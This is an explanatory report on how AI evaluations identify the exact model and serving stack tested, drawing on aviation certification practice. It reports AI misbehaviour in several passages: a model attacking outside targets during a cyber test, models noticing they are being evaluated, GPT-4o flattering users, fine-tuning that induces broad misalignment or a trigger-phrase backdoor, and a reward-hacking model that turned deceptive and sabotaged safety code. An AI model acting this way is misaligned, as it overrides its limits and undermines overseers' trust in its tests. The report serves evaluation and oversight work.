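5. A reader checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

In 2025, a team at the University of Cambridge used a Llama 3.1 model to demonstrate a way to tie a score to one set of weights without showing the evaluator the weights. The evaluator can also keep the questions from the developer.

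Running a model in a protected area appears to slow it only modestly. In measurements published in 2024, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, slowed most typical queries by less than 7 per cent, mainly because encrypted data had to be moved in and out of the chip. Adapting the tests probably takes more work. A multiple-choice exam fits easily into a protected area, but a test in which the model browses the web for hours or experts grade the answers does not.

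A bigger worry is that an attacker could forge such statements. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, which would make forgery possible. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a developer with a motive to cheat may own the building that houses it. The evaluation would be more convincing on a machine that neither the developer nor its cloud provider controls.

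### A system card beside a configuration index

A configuration index has eleven kinds of entry, and most have a counterpart for an AI model. The last column gives the usual practice, though individual cards differ.

| Entry in a configuration index | Counterpart for an AI model | What system cards usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | Model name and dated version | The name, and the date of the card |
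| Executable object code | The weights on the servers | No identifier beyond the name |
| Parameter data item files | Adapters, built-in instructions and settings | Some settings, such as how long the model may reason |
| Source code | Training code and training data | A general description |
| Life cycle data | Tests, with their versions and results | Detailed results, but few version numbers |
| Archive | Where the developer keeps the tested weights, and for how long | Little or nothing |
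| Build instructions | How the developer turned a checkpoint into the served model | Little or nothing |
| Environment index | Test software, tools and hardware | A partial description |
| Integrity checks | Hashes of the weights and settings | Little or nothing |

A competitor would learn almost nothing from the number of the tested checkpoint or from a promise to keep that checkpoint for ten years. Developers do have good commercial reasons to keep some other details private, above all the training data and code.

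The entry for life cycle data deserves more attention because tests, like models, can have versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The GPT-6 Astra card gives both figures. A report that gave only one, without the wording of the instructions, would be misleading even if it identified the model's weights exactly. After publishing the card, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

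Errors in the test set-up can also change a model's scores. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A hash of the weights would have been identical before and after the correction. An auditor needs a record of the settings to find such a mistake. In an aviation project, those settings would be part of the approved test procedure.

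STREAM, a standard that a group of researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state which versions of a model they tested and which safeguards were active, among many other details. The GPT-6 Astra card provides some of this information. It separates the helpful-only results from the others but does not identify the checkpoint behind either set. Because STREAM calls for a description and not a hash, a developer could meet the standard without giving anyone a way to check which model was tested.

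A fuller record need not be long. For an invented model called Larch 3, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released version | larch-3-2026-10-14, checkpoint 48,900 |
| Tested version | Checkpoint 48,200 |
| Canonical hashes | One for each checkpoint, with the rules for computing them |
| Difference | 700 further steps of training on refusals |
| Settings | Maximum reasoning effort, web access on, safeguards off |
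| Test | Chemistry test, version 2.3 |
| Tests repeated on the released version | All tests of resistance to misuse; a sample of 200 chemistry questions |
| Retention | Both checkpoints kept until October 2036 |

The lines giving the difference and the repeated tests are the most useful, because a reader can use them to judge whether the old chemistry results still apply. An auditor can later use the hashes to confirm that the lines above them are true.

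### Publishing hashes or giving auditors access

Supporters of published hashes can point out that a developer that already stores its checkpoints could compute one in minutes. Publishing it would reveal no trade secrets if the developer hashed the weights together with a secret random number. The developer has to compute the hash before a dispute begins, because afterwards it could choose which weights to use. A published hash would also protect honest developers, who could prove that they had not swapped the model.

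The case for putting access first is that uncertainty about which model was tested is seldom an evaluation's main weakness. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of its runs that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given the short testing time and Astra's frequent awareness of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Knowing the exact checkpoint would not have changed that conclusion, but more time or better access to older models might have. Apollo could not read the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's.

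Hashes are more useful to auditors who have access. An auditor inside the company can hash the weights on the servers, compare them with the tested checkpoint and ask an engineer about any difference, which an outsider with the same hash cannot do. If a developer had to choose between providing hashes and giving auditors more time and deeper access, it should choose the latter. But developers can usually do both, and an auditor who arrives a year after release will need to know which of several hundred checkpoints to ask for.

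## Why identical weights can behave differently

A hash can confirm that two companies have the same model weights, but their customers may still get different answers. Each company runs the weights in its own *serving stack*, the hardware, software, settings, prompts and filters between the weights and the user. A test result therefore applies to one set of weights in one serving stack, and a report that identifies only the weights does not fully identify what the evaluators tested.

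### What else determines an answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses the scores to pick the next token.

| Part of the serving stack | What it does | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps for each number | Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits saves memory but shifts the scores |
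| Chips | Do the arithmetic | Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order |
| Kernels | Small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers | A new version may round at a different point |
| Batching | Groups several users' requests so that a chip can process them together | The size of the group can affect the order of the additions |
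| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks a token | A more random setting produces more varied answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | A limit on length can make the model leave out useful steps |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run code | A model with a calculator gets more sums right |
| Filters | Check requests and answers for prohibited content | A filter can block an answer or send the request to another model |

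An evaluation also needs a *test harness*, the program that gives the model its tasks, returns the results of its tool calls and controls when each attempt ends. If the harness ends every attempt after 50 steps, a model that needs 60 steps to solve a task will fail it.

The most important sampling setting is usually the *temperature*, T. The probability that the software picks a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 5 and 4. The software picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always produce the same answer, but on most commercial services it doesn't.

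### How other users' requests change the answer

A new compiler setting can change an aircraft program's rounded totals by reordering its additions. On an AI server, a change in the number of other users alone can reorder the additions and change the totals.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for running AI models, has many cores that work in parallel. When the server is busy, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine their results.

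Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits, and that the score for the token "Queens" is the sum of 100 and seven values of 0.4:

- *Busy server, one core.* The core adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. The same thing happens six more times, so the score is 100.
- *Quiet server, two cores.* The first core adds 100 and three of the small values, and also gets 100. The second core adds the other four and gets 1.6. Together they make 101.6, which rounds to 102.

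The exact sum is 102.8. If the rival token "New" scores 101 in both cases, the model writes "New" on the busy server and "Queens" on the quiet one. Real computers keep more digits when they add, though many models store numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three decimal digits of precision. The rounding difference doesn't change which token the model picks when one is far ahead, but it can when two are nearly tied. The model then continues from the chosen token, so the rest of the answer may also change.

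Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports the results of giving the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

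Thinking Machines found that such differences are not explained by cores finishing in a random order, which engineers often blame. When its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. A typical server would also repeat its answers exactly if exactly the same group of requests arrived together, but users can't control which other requests arrive with theirs.

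The researchers then wrote kernels that add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new kernels were slower: in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version. A developer could use the slower kernels for evaluations and keep the faster ones for customers, but it would then be testing a slightly different serving stack from the one they use.

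Fixed-order kernels do not guarantee the same result on a different chip or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the number of GPUs, their version or the batch size could significantly change a model's responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps and so have more opportunities to diverge. An evaluator who runs a test once gets one of several possible scores. Repeating the test shows how much the score varies in that serving stack, but not how it would change in another.

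### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Rounding differences are usually harmless, but errors in a serving stack can make a model noticeably worse. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure:

1. *Requests went to the wrong servers.* From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 reached servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load raised the share to 16 per cent at the worst point, on 31 August.
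2. *A wrong setting corrupted the output.* From 25 August, some servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors.
3. *A compiler fault removed the best token.* New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for the TPUs. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

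The model calculated its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic worked around a symptom of this in December 2024, then removed the workaround in August 2025 because its engineers thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second problem. A fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

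Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also took time to work out which models were affected, and added Claude Opus 3 to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

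An outside evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 when misrouting was at its worst could have had about one request in six go to the wrong servers. The model's name would have been correct, and a hash of the weights would probably have matched too. To explain a strange result later, the evaluator would have needed the date and time of each request and Anthropic's records of which server answered it.

The software around a model can cause similar trouble even when the servers work properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The third was a new system prompt instruction to keep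 messages short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test.

Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. During those weeks, evaluation results from the API would have overstated how well Claude Code worked, and results from Claude Code would have understated what the model could do.

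### Tests of whether an endpoint serves the stated model

A provider can also change the model itself. Many companies sell access to the same open models, each through its own *endpoints*, the addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model. A provider can cut its costs by rounding the weights or quietly substituting a cheaper model. Customers see only text, so researchers have developed statistical tests to detect these changes.

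In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared endpoints with a reference copy that they ran from the published weights. They sent both the same prompts, typically 25 with about ten answers to each, and counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. The test flagged an endpoint if its answers matched the reference answers less often than answers from the same source matched each other, by more than chance would explain.

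In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Even allowing for reference weights in either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, they found that 11 endpoints differed from the reference. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A difference in output does not show its cause, which could be rounded weights, a watermark in the text or an error in the sampling software.

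More recent work focuses on avoiding false alarms. An honest provider may apply a default system prompt or discourage the model from repeating itself, and either choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how unlikely each returned answer would be if that model had written it. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best fits all the answers, which accounts for most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

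Across 26 honest endpoints, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In 13 of 16 scenarios, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of using 200 requests to catch a provider that substituted another model in a tenth of its answers. Gao and colleagues' method, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, caught none of these substitutions in the scenarios where *API-TAIL* compares the two. But at ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* reports, the test never detected the substitution when a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the Qwen model, served by its developer's own platform. Similar models can be hard to tell apart by their text, and evaluators may care most about such small updates.

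#### Watching for changes over time

An auditor without access to the weights can also compare an endpoint with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each endpoint reported for the first token of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, so the researchers compared averages and found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported probabilities.

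In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use near-ties like the one between "Queens" and "New" to detect changes. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. These prompts are very sensitive because even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie. They tried the method on 131 endpoints. It reacts to new chips and kernels as well as new weights, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has changed, but it is a reason to ask the provider what happened.

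As AI agents do more of their work through tools, an auditor may have less text to examine. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes identifying the model behind an agent from the tools the agent picks in a set of standard situations.

#### Research on the wrong model

Some published research may describe a different model from the one it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints from three popular services, 11 failed a check of the model's characteristic style. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the three resellers. According to the paper, a failed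 check supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it.

Even if evaluators avoid resellers, they cannot confirm that an endpoint serves the checkpoint described in the system card when the model's weights are secret. Without a reference copy to run, they can compare the endpoint's answers only with those from the developer's official service or with the endpoint's own earlier answers.

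With the provider's help, an auditor can check much more closely. Software normally picks tokens with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method where the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the provider's seed and compares the tokens. Rounding errors still cause a few differences, but within 300 tokens the method could almost perfectly distinguish a correct copy from one with its weights rounded to 4 bits. An auditor inside the company could use this method on a secret model.

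### Why aviation tests software on its target computer

Aircraft developers face a milder form of this problem when they test a program on a bench. Under DO-178C, the preferred test set-up is the program running in its *target computer*, the type of computer that will fly, in a close simulation of the aircraft environment. Developers can count tests on an emulator toward certification, but they must run selected tests on the target computer because some errors appear only there. Because the authority approves the program together with that computer, a new processor puts the old results in question even if the program stays the same.

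Avionics designers also limit how programs on the same computer can affect each other. When several functions share a processor, each gets its own memory and time slots, so a busy maintenance function should not change the airspeed reading. AI providers instead fill their chips with whatever requests arrive, because idle chips are expensive.

#### Machine-learned components

Engineers usually train an aircraft's neural network on one kind of computer and run it on another. Suppose a manufacturer trains a network to find the runway in a camera image. The training computers use 32-bit numbers, but the aircraft's computer may be fast enough only with 8-bit numbers. The network in the aircraft will then have different weights from the one the engineers trained.

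EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not law, distinguishes the *trained model* from the *inference model*, the version that runs on the target platform. The applicant should identify every conversion between the two, including the tools and hardware used, and assess how each one affects behaviour and performance. The applicant should also assess the differences between the training and target platforms, and verify the inference model itself. EASA expects the usual configuration management for all of this, including versions, baselines, change control and archiving, so the trained model is controlled like a source file. The paper covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

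The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for the same purpose, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. In its drafts, the team that trains a model writes a description complete enough for another team to implement it. The description includes a criterion for how closely the implementation must match:

- *Exact replication* means that the implementation preserves the trained model's behaviour without any difference.
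- *Approximate replication* allows differences within stated limits, and the developer has to show that the result still meets its requirements.

The 8-bit runway detector could meet only the approximate criterion. Its developers might allow the detected runway edge to move by half a pixel, then test that limit on the target computer with thousands of images. They would have to base the limit on what the landing system can tolerate, not on what the converted model achieves.

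The joint standard was still a draft in November 2025, when EASA published its first proposal for regulatory material on trustworthy AI. Consultation on that proposal ran into February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general provisions to particular areas of aviation. So at the start of 2026, applicants had no finished counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning and still had to agree on a method with the authority for each project.

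Approximate replication is a more useful standard for a large language model on a shared server than identical answers, which are unrealistic when the batch size changes from one second to the next. A developer could state in advance how far a score may differ between the test set-up and the public service, and then measure the actual difference.

### An environment record for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation needs a broader record than aviation's environment index, because the serving stack is part of what the evaluators are testing. For Larch 3, an invented model, it might contain these entries:

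| Entry | Example | Reason to keep it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Weights in 8 bits, calculations in 16 | Slight: it gives competitors a clue about costs |
| Chips | Eight GPUs of one named type per copy | Slight, for the same reason |
| Serving software | Build 5.14, with its hash and compiler version | Strong for the code, little for the build number |
| Batching | Standard kernels, up to 64 requests at a time | Moderate: efficient batching is a commercial advantage |
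| Sampling | Temperature 1, maximum reasoning effort, limit of 100,000 tokens | None |
| System prompt | Version 31, with its hash | Moderate: it may reveal product plans or help attackers |
| Tools | Web browser and Python, with versions | None |
| Filters | Input filter on, output filter off | Strong for the detection rules, none for whether a filter was on |
| Test harness | Version 2.3, 200 steps per task | Little for the settings, strong for unpublished questions |
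| Route and time | Public API, 12 to 14 October, with request numbers | None for the dates; server logs may contain private data |
| Repetition | Ten runs per task, with the spread of scores | None |
| Reference answers | 100 answers to each of 50 short prompts | Strong for the prompts |

With the reference answers, an auditor could repeat the prompts later and check whether the service still behaves as it did during the test. Like an electronic part number, the answers help identify what is running, though less precisely. The evaluator should keep the prompts secret, because a provider that knew them could send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one.

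Providers treat some of this information as sensitive. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about changes they had detected, two providers replied that they could not share details. Anthropic wrote that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure", as quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's post *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. But it published its chip types, number formats and the name of a compiler setting when it had a good reason to explain itself, which suggests that these details are less sensitive than the code or the filter rules.

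For entries that need protection, the developer can publish a version number and a hash that includes a secret random number, and show the contents to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would then know, for example, that the test used system prompt 31, and the auditor could check whether customers were getting the same one.

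## When a changed AI model must be evaluated again

When a developer changes a model after testing it, someone has to decide which of the old results still hold, even if the developer kept a complete record of the tested model and its serving stack. Developers of airborne software use change impact analysis for this. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and they change their models much more often.

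### How a model changes after its evaluation

| Change | Example | Do the weights change? | Old results most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the model on another month of conversations | Yes | Potentially all of them |
| Fine-tuning | A bank trains the model on its own documents | Yes, unless the changes are in a separate adapter | Refusals, and behaviour outside banking |
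| Compression | The developer rounds the weights to save memory | Yes | Scores on hard tasks, and rare behaviour |
| New tools | The model gets a web browser | No | Tests of what the model can do |
| New prompts | The system prompt now calls for shorter answers | No | Tone, completeness and refusals |
| Altered safeguards | The developer relaxes a filter | No | Tests of resistance to misuse |

New tools, prompts and safeguards, like adapters, leave the hash of the main weights unchanged.

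### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

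OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its engineers typically tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated the combined model. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data.

One of the changes added a *reward signal* based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

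Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release:

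| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, mostly of harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

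OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, "GPT-4o" could therefore have referred to the old model, the new model, or the new model with a different prompt.

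Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

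The evidence came from the right version, as it did with the Boeing 777 fault, but nobody had run the test needed to find the problem. Identifying the model more precisely would not have prevented the release.

### The rules in late 2026

Most rules that would now cover such an update are newer than the update. In the European Union, the main text is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted as heads of its working groups. Developers who sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

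California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) has applied since January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match the Californian law more closely, and the new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

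| Rule | Trigger | Who decides whether a change qualifies | Does the report have to name a version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined" | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | It must describe the versions on the market, but needs no checkpoint number or hash |
| SB 53 | Deployment of "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | The developer | No, only a release date |
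| RAISE Act | The same as in SB 53 | The developer, subject to any rules that New York's financial regulator makes | No, only a release date |

#### The EU Code

The Code lists changes that can undermine the case for a model, such as further training, access to more tools, or more computing power for each answer. A serious incident or a better test method can also undermine it, even if the model stays the same. If a deliberate change triggers an update of the report, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

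For its most capable models, the developer also updates the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed in any relevant way or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The report must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. For the invented model Larch 3, the developer might write that the argument assumes no web access. An engineer who later wanted to add a browser would then know to reopen the assessment. A company will also find it harder to explain away a condition that it wrote down before it had a product to ship.

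The Code also has a counterpart to reusing previously approved software. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model for a particular risk, which exempts it from some duties, if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk;
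- there are no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but models released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without it. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

These conditions work better for capabilities than for behaviour. A benchmark can show that a new model knows no more virology than the old one. But the GPT-4o update had a behavioural difference that OpenAI did not know about at release, so a condition about *known* differences might not have prevented the release. Small benchmarks are also a weakness, because if two equally good models each solve about half of 200 questions, and their errors are independent, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

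The developer must keep its documentation for at least ten years after release. The documentation listed in the Code covers the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards but not its weights, so a developer could comply and still be unable to test the old model again.

#### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but does not directly require it to repeat any tests. A large developer must include a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and a system card can serve as the report. The section does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must publish how they determine whether a modification is substantial. Smaller developers of such models must also report substantial modifications, but do not have to publish any criteria.

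New York could become more specific, because the RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power that it could use to define a substantial modification. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill as introduced, adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training. A model above the limit therefore remains covered after an update that needed very little computing power. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law.

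Illinois has adopted the same trigger in a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. An auditor might be able to challenge a developer's decision that a change was too small to report, which is hard to do from the published documents alone.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold open, since a fixed definition might soon cover the wrong changes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But under the current wording, developers have to judge whether a change is substantial, and they may need to run the tests to find out, as with OpenAI's April update, which the company expected to be fairly subtle.

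#### Developers' own frameworks

The largest developers also have voluntary safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that these policies commit developers to testing whether models are approaching dangerous levels of capability.

OpenAI's policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which is dated ten days before the GPT-4o update. It covers new frontier models, updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in deployment that make an earlier report inapplicable. OpenAI decides whether a change qualifies. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An update that made a model more flattering but no more capable would therefore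 not have triggered a new assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for the Californian law and the EU Code, but said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained its foundation.

Anthropic has moved from testing each model against fixed levels towards periodic reports on all its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates the change to version 3.0 of the company's policy, in February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic planned a Risk Report every three to six months, with an additional discussion when it released a significantly more capable model. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also provides for outside review of these reports. The first report included a list of all Claude models by release date. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to recognise a change as important before assessing it, but a harmful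 update could be in use for months before the next report.

### Why impact analysis transfers only in part

Impact analysis depends on trace links from requirements through code to tests, but no document links a requirement for an AI model to particular weights. Training adjusts the weights together until the answers score well, and the same weights may help answer questions about both chemistry and poetry. A model's weights also have no barriers like those between functions on an aircraft computer.

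Apart from tracing, the steps of the analysis also work well for AI models. A developer can name the version it evaluated, list every change since, choose the tests to repeat and report the results. But an avionics supplier needs tracing to be able to repeat 180 tests instead of 5,000.

Tracing also works for parts outside the weights. Suppose the developer of Larch 3 adds an output filter that can only block answers. Results from tests run with filters off still hold because the new filter does not affect them, so the developer needs to repeat only the tests of the complete product. If the developer instead adds a web browser, the old results still describe the model without one but may understate what the product can do.

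The FAA's committee on changed products wanted applicants to treat an item as affected by a change if they could not determine whether it was. A developer could apply the same rule when a model's weights change, so that no earlier result about behaviour would carry over to a new checkpoint until a test supported it. Such caution seems warranted because several experiments have found that the effects of small changes in training are not always local.

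### Small changes with wide effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, the best-known of these experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including praise for enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

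In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either, if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and an engineer could not have worked that out from the number of examples or the amount of training.

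In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. It would almost certainly have passed a test suite that did not contain the phrase.

Later work made the effect easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. The researchers also produced it in a model with 14 billion weights by adding a single-layer adapter with fewer than 20,000 trained numbers.

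All these experiments used deliberately bad examples, which a careful developer would try to keep out of its training data. A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of tests.

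The secure-code control is evidence that many small updates do not have wide effects. But a developer cannot tell which ones do from the size or subject of the change, so it has to check how the new version behaves.

### Running the same tests on every version

The most direct approach is to run a large automated suite of regression tests on every version. These tests cost little compared with training, so a developer does not need trace links to decide which ones to skip. The EU Code similarly provides for lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as after a set time, a set amount of training or the addition of a new tool.

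There is good evidence that such tests detect changes in a model's behaviour, but their scores can greatly exaggerate a loss of ability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On a test that asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the model's score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. But all the numbers were prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes" and none by always answering "no". After Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that were not prime, the scores were 84 and 51 per cent.

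A suite also reveals only the behaviour it covers, as with the GPT-4o update. In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training made the cheating model behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded the problem was gone.

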